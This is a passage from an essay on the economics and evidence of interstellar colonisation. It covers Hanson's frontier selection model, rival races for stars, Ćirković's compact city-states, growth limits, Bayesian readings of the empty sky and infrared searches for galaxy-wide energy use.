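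The formula assumes that the agents decide independently, but they may not. Agents in one system face the same physics and the same distances, so if self-replicating probes didn't work, or if growth at home never ended, they would all stay, however many there were. But differences in patience or taste can't keep everyone at home, because one patient agent is enough to start colonisation.

The objection would also fail if a single agent, often called a singleton, controlled the whole system, since the earlier sections examined the decision such an agent would face. Cannell thinks strong singletons are unlikely or impossible at a billionfold speed-up. This weakens his own case, because without a singleton nobody could stop a launch.

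The other possibility is a ban that everyone obeys, but it would have to last a very long time. If it had a one in a million chance each year of lapsing for long enough to let a probe out, it would probably fail within 700,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the yearly risk could be no more than about seven in ten billion (calculated). Enforcement is at least possible while everyone lives in one star system, but would be far harder once they spread to others. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that no conqueror could hold colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime.

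### Hanson's model of the frontier

Once many agents are launching probes, their original goals may matter less than which of them get furthest. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson models a wave of colonisation that has already been spreading for a long time. In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A colony at an oasis grows for a while and then launches seeds, probes that can found further colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unsettled oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

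A resource function, written here as M(a), gives the resources that a colony has a years after its founding. If a seed costs c, the colony can launch M(a)/c of them. Many seeds die on the way, from breakdowns or collisions with dust. A seed that flies d light-years at speed v lands a + d/v years after its parent colony began, so the frontier advances at an average speed of

w = d/(a + d/v)

The colonists choose when to launch, how far and how fast the seeds fly, and how much protection they carry. Selection determines which choices survive at the leading edge. If a strategy let a lineage multiply while it kept up with the frontier, its members could give up a little of that increase to launch sooner or fly further, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no increase left to give up. At a stable leading edge, only one of the seeds each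 colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony.

The best time to launch follows from this. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, the distance at which one survivor remains is proportional to ln(M(a)/c). Putting that distance into the formula for w shows that the frontier is fastest when

ln(M(a)/c)/a

is as large as possible. This quantity is the colony's average growth rate since it began, after allowing for the cost of a seed. While the colony's resources are growing faster than the average, waiting raises the average. Once they are growing more slowly, waiting lowers it. Colonists at the frontier therefore don't launch until local growth has begun to slow.

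In an invented example, a colony doubles its resources every year for 70 years and then stops growing. Building a seed takes 1,024 times the resources the colony started with, and the seed flies at 90 percent of the speed of light. Half of the remaining seeds fail in every ten light-years of flight.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light-years) | Years per generation | Frontier speed (share of light speed) |
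|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 100 | 131 | 76.3% |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 300 | 373 | 80.4% |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 600 | 737 | 81.4% |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 600 | 767 | 78.3% |

Colonists who leave after 40 years fall behind those who wait for 70, and so do colonists who stay another 30 years after growth has stopped.

Protection also helps greatly under these conditions. Halving the death rate per light-year reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million seeds that penetrate twice as far are as effective as a trillion ordinary ones.

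### Patience at the frontier

Far from its origin, the wave may settle into a fixed shape that moves outwards at speed w. Hanson shows that the value of landing a seed then depends only on how far behind the leading edge it lands, not on the date. Colonists therefore do not discount returns for delay, however long, if those returns keep pace with the wave. In the example, they would value a seed that lands 814 light-years further out in 1,000 years exactly as much as one that lands here today.

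The colonists are much less patient about returns that stay in one place. After 1,000 years, the front is 814 light-years further away, so a seed that lands here then is worth less to them. In Hanson's equations, colonists launch when their resources are growing at the same rate as they discount further waiting. This resembles the growth-rate rule for a single agent, except that the frontier's movement sets the rate that growth at home has to beat.

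Such colonists would be of little use to an agent that wants computation, because a colony that spends resources on computing expands more slowly than one that spends everything on seeds. But the agent could design its own probes to behave like the fastest colonists until no empty stars remained, and only then start computing. If the additional instructions slowed its probes by one part in a million, they would arrive about four weeks late after 75,000 light-years (calculated). Over an unlimited distance, probes with any handicap would eventually lose the race, but the galaxy would run out of empty stars first. The agent would have to be sure that its probes would then switch to computing.

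### What selection leaves open about the first launcher

Hanson's result concerns lineages that are already spreading, so it can't show that the first launcher profits. Agents that stay at home never enter the contest at the frontier. A self-interested founder might gain nothing from winning that contest, because descendants on the far side of the galaxy may add nothing to its captured share. Even the lineage doesn't multiply at the leading edge, where each colony leaves one successor on average.

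Hanson applies the model to the earliest colonists only if they already have the preferences that selection would eventually favour, or want their descendants to win. He infers that in that case they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has tended to speed up through history, starts to slow down.

The model also assumes fixed technology and risk-neutral colonists. Hanson thinks both assumptions need most attention early in the process. A lineage with many seeds far apart can treat each one as a small bet, but a founder with one home system can lose everything at once.

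Selection also depends on colonies wanting different things and being free to act on what they want. If a founder kept every colony loyal to a single plan, selection would not operate, and the founder's preferences would decide how far the colonies spread and what they did on arrival.

### Racing for the same star

Rivals also affect the first launcher more directly. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that a late coloniser may start with somewhat better resources but will face competitors whose lead it can't overcome. A patient agent that waits a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime, unless a rival takes the star in the meantime.

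A race can use up much of what it is for. Suppose that n equal rivals want one star, and each one's chance of getting it is its share of everything that they all spend. In equilibrium, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the star's value. Two rivals spend a quarter of the value each and have an even chance of winning, so each gains a quarter on average. Ten rivals spend 90 percent of the value between them, and each gains 1 percent on average. Ten that divided the star peacefully would get 10 percent each. (The contest is invented, and the figures are calculated from it.)

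All the rivals would therefore do better if they divided the stars before anyone launched. Dividing them would be difficult once probes were in flight, but rivals who still lived in one system could watch each other's launchers.

They would not have to divide the stars equally, because some agents value them much more than others do. Suppose two agents have equal claims to a Sun-like star whose output would start to arrive after 500 years. The first discounts at 7 percent a year, so it values that output at about 6 × 10^−16 of the same output at home now. It would give up its claim for any permanent supply above about 240 gigawatts, starting now. The second discounts at 0.1 percent and would trade as much as 61 percent of the Sun's output for the whole star, before subtracting the resources needed for the mission. Almost any trade between these two amounts would leave both better off (calculated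 from the model).

Agents with different value functions could make similar trades. An agent that already gets nearly everything it wants from its share of the Sun has little use for a second star, so it might give up its claim to one in exchange for protection. Its natural trading partner is an agent with linear values.

Nobody can enforce a title to an empty system, so the seller is in effect offering a promise not to launch. The buyer could pay in yearly instalments and stop if the seller broke the promise. Some agents might threaten to launch just to be paid for staying, but distant stars would still go mostly to the agents who wanted them most. A majority that preferred to stay at home would then have a reason to let the others go.

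### The case for compact civilisations

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković gives reasons to expect nearly all civilisations to stay close to home. He compares two deliberately simplified kinds of civilisation. An "empire-state" keeps expanding and uses the resources of more and more stars. A "city-state" stays compact, relies on its home system and perhaps a few neighbours, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. Ćirković thinks advanced civilisations are more likely to become city-states.

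Ćirković's case centres on efficiency. He argues that delays, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilisation less efficient once it grows beyond a certain size. A civilisation that wants control over its environment should also prefer simulated surroundings, because it can reshape them at will, which it can never do with physical ones. Even the death of its star need not force it to leave. Fusion releases less than 1 percent of a star's mass as usable energy, and he estimates that the remnant's gravity could supply at least ten times as much.

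He also doubts that empires are profitable, judging that colonial expansion on Earth cost more than it brought in, most clearly for Spain and Portugal. He expects costs to rise steeply if other civilisations already occupy the target systems. Forces large enough to conquer other systems could be turned against a civilisation's own citizens, and colonists might destroy native life. He counts no more than about two dozen empires in human history, far fewer than the number of city-states, though he admits that the historical argument is his weakest.

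Most of these arguments have little force for an agent that only wants more computation. The energy in a stellar remnant is a reason to value the second star more, since it will leave a remnant too. Spain and Portugal had to supply and defend their colonies, whereas a probe in an empty system can use local materials. Concerns about oppressing citizens do not apply to an agent that has none. The argument about delay is better, but delay does not reduce the total amount of computation a colony performs.

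Ćirković treats Hanson's wasteful race as almost a proof by absurdity that expansion is a mistake. He argues that civilisations can foresee the waste, so they are likely to commit early to a different path. This gives everyone a reason to agree not to race, but it gives no single agent a reason to hold back while others go. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. That would enforce the agreement, but the city-states would need to act across interstellar distances. He already expects even these compact civilisations to launch networks of tiny probes to watch the galaxy.

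### Sustainable growth and overcrowding

Limits to growth could also explain why civilisations stay compact. As Wright and colleagues describe it, the "Sustainability Solution" that Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed in 2009 is that exponential growth can't last. Civilisations that grow fast collapse, while those that grow slowly or not at all may survive for a long time. Neither kind keeps up exponential colonisation for long enough to fill a galaxy.

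In 2002, McInnes gave a physical version of the argument, called the light cage. If a civilisation draws its resources from an expanding sphere and grows by 1 percent a year, the edge of the sphere has to move faster than light once its radius passes about 300 light-years (calculated from the volume of a sphere). McInnes expected the civilisation then either to collapse or to control its growth.

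Wright and colleagues accept that exponential growth soon meets physical limits, but they see no reason why this must cause a permanent collapse, since growth could slow down instead. They also see no reason why a collapse in one system would spread to colonies light-years away, which could hardly share an economy with it. Even if individual civilisations often failed, colonisation would continue as long as they usually launched a successful ship first.

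They also reject the assumption that overcrowding or shortages drive colonisation. Ships could not carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet. Small groups of Europeans settled the Americas for various social and political reasons, and they could do so because they had ships that could cross the ocean and the means to support themselves on the other side. A stable civilisation with no population growth might launch ships for equally varied reasons.

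Very few launches would be enough to fill the galaxy. Wright and colleagues imagine ships that travel at 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and have a range of about 33 light-years. Technology never improves, and each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years. Stars drift past each other at speeds similar to the ships', so every colony keeps meeting new neighbours. The colonies mix through the galaxy like a gas and fill it within 10^8 to 10^9 years. Sustainable colonies speed this up because they last long enough to launch many ships.

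A self-interested agent would seldom pay for such a ship. At that speed the trip to Proxima takes 42,000 years, and even at the energy cost of the cheapest mission, the break-even rate would be only about 0.1 percent a year (calculated from the model). However, the agent could use faster probes, and would have a reason to launch them if growth at home ended.

### What the silence is evidence for

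Cannell also uses the empty sky as evidence. In a comment on his essay, he considers four possibilities: the universe holds either many alien civilisations or none, and civilisations either expand or turn inwards. Many expanding civilisations would be visible, and we see none, so that combination is ruled out. He concludes that this makes inward growth more likely, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

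He is right about the direction, but the size of the change depends on how likely aliens were in the first place. Let a be the probability, before looking at the sky, that many civilisations exist close enough for us to notice if they expanded. If that is independent of what civilisations do, silence multiplies the odds that they stay at home by

1/(1 − a)

The table starts from a 10 percent probability that civilisations stay at home, and its results are calculated from Bayes' rule.

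| Probability of many civilisations before looking | Probability that civilisations stay at home, after silence | Probability of many civilisations, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% |

Someone who was nearly certain that the galaxy was full of civilisations should be convinced by the empty sky that they stay at home, but anyone who thought civilisations unlikely learns almost nothing about what they want, because a galaxy without any would look empty whether or not civilisations tend to expand. Hanson notes that no known observation is puzzling if each star system is extremely unlikely to start an expanding wave of colonisation, even with more than 10^20 systems in view.

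One argument for a high starting probability comes from the age of planets. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009), a review of proposed answers, cites calculations that Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are typically about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, and puts the time needed to colonise the galaxy at between one million and a hundred million years. Civilisations on those planets would therefore have had plenty of time to reach us. But the ages show only how long life has had to develop, not whether it ever produced a civilisation.

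Staying at home can explain the silence of a crowded galaxy only if nearly every civilisation makes that choice and keeps to it. If each civilisation has an independent 1 percent chance of expanding visibly, the chance that none of a hundred does so is 37 percent. For a thousand civilisations it is about 4 in 100,000, and for ten thousand about 2 × 10^−44 (calculated).

Wright and colleagues call the failure to notice this the monocultural fallacy. They trace the point to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who observed in 1975 that a civilisation with no interest in space travel might develop one a thousand years later, and that its lack of interest would not explain why others had stayed away too. In his review, Ćirković similarly prefers explanations that need few independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst that halts life across a large part of the galaxy, to those in which every civilisation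 happens to destroy itself. His city-states do rather badly by this standard, unless some common cause keeps them all compact. In *Against the Empire* he had claimed only that the silence weakly supports them.

The best defence of Cannell's inference is probably that economics might provide a common cause, since every civilisation faces the same speed of light and the same laws of thermodynamics. The cause would have to be something like permanent growth at home, or probes that cost vastly more than Armstrong and Sandberg estimate. A high discount rate would not be enough by itself, because physics does not require every agent to have one.

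The absence of colonists nearby is weaker evidence against colonisation than it seems, because we could hardly have evolved in a system they had already taken over. Observers like us would find their own planet unclaimed even if colonisation were common elsewhere. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that other galaxies offer a better test.

Colonists may also have come and gone. In Hanson's model, those left behind by the frontier hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations, so most of the colonised region is quiet and a few oases remain untouched. He suggests that colonists might leave starlight unused because collecting it takes too long to be worth the effort. That is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which self-replicating machines turn Mercury into solar collectors in 31 years. A slower second wave might also use what the first had left. Hanson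 proposes looking for evidence such as a distant wall of frontier activity, debris from failed seeds, and a local shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth.

### Searches for galaxy-wide energy use

Astronomers can test for some kinds of expansion without guessing how aliens communicate. Unless a civilisation stores the starlight energy it uses, it must eventually release that energy as waste heat, which would usually appear as infrared light. Wright and colleagues expect a civilisation that uses more than a few percent of the available energy to markedly change the infrared brightness of its star or galaxy.

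Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. This is evidence against large swarms of collectors around those stars, at least if the swarms run at about 300 kelvin. The survey might have missed colder swarms, which would need less energy to erase each bit.

The largest search reported in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) covered about 100,000 other galaxies and found no galaxy-wide civilisation. If the search would have detected every such civilisation, the share of galaxies with one is probably below about three in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence (calculated). That is strong evidence against the idea that most galaxies produce a civilisation that soon fills them.

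The empty sky is much weaker evidence about what rare civilisations do. Olson assumes that civilisations able to fill a galaxy will often go on to fill others. If they were common, they would have filled the universe before humanity could appear, so our arrival in an untouched galaxy limits how common they can be. He modelled 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 10 to 90 percent of the speed of light and various assumptions about when life appears. In nearly all of them, we would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to expect to see a single such civilisation. Fast expanders are especially hard to see because they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. At 90 percent of light speed, the expected number visible is below one, however far we look.

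If a survey should contain E visible civilisations on average, the chance that it finds none is e^(−E). An empty result counts heavily against expansion when E is 3, because its probability is then only 5 percent, but it is almost no evidence against expansion when E is 0.01, because its probability is then 99 percent.

A single self-interested agent might leave no trace in such a survey even if it launched as many probes as it could justify. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the agent in the earlier example would send fast probes to nearly 300,000 stars at most, about a millionth of the galaxy's stars. The waste heat from colonies there would be lost in the light of the other stars. Surveys of distant galaxies mainly test whether colonies found further colonies, which is a decision for the colonists rather than the original agent.
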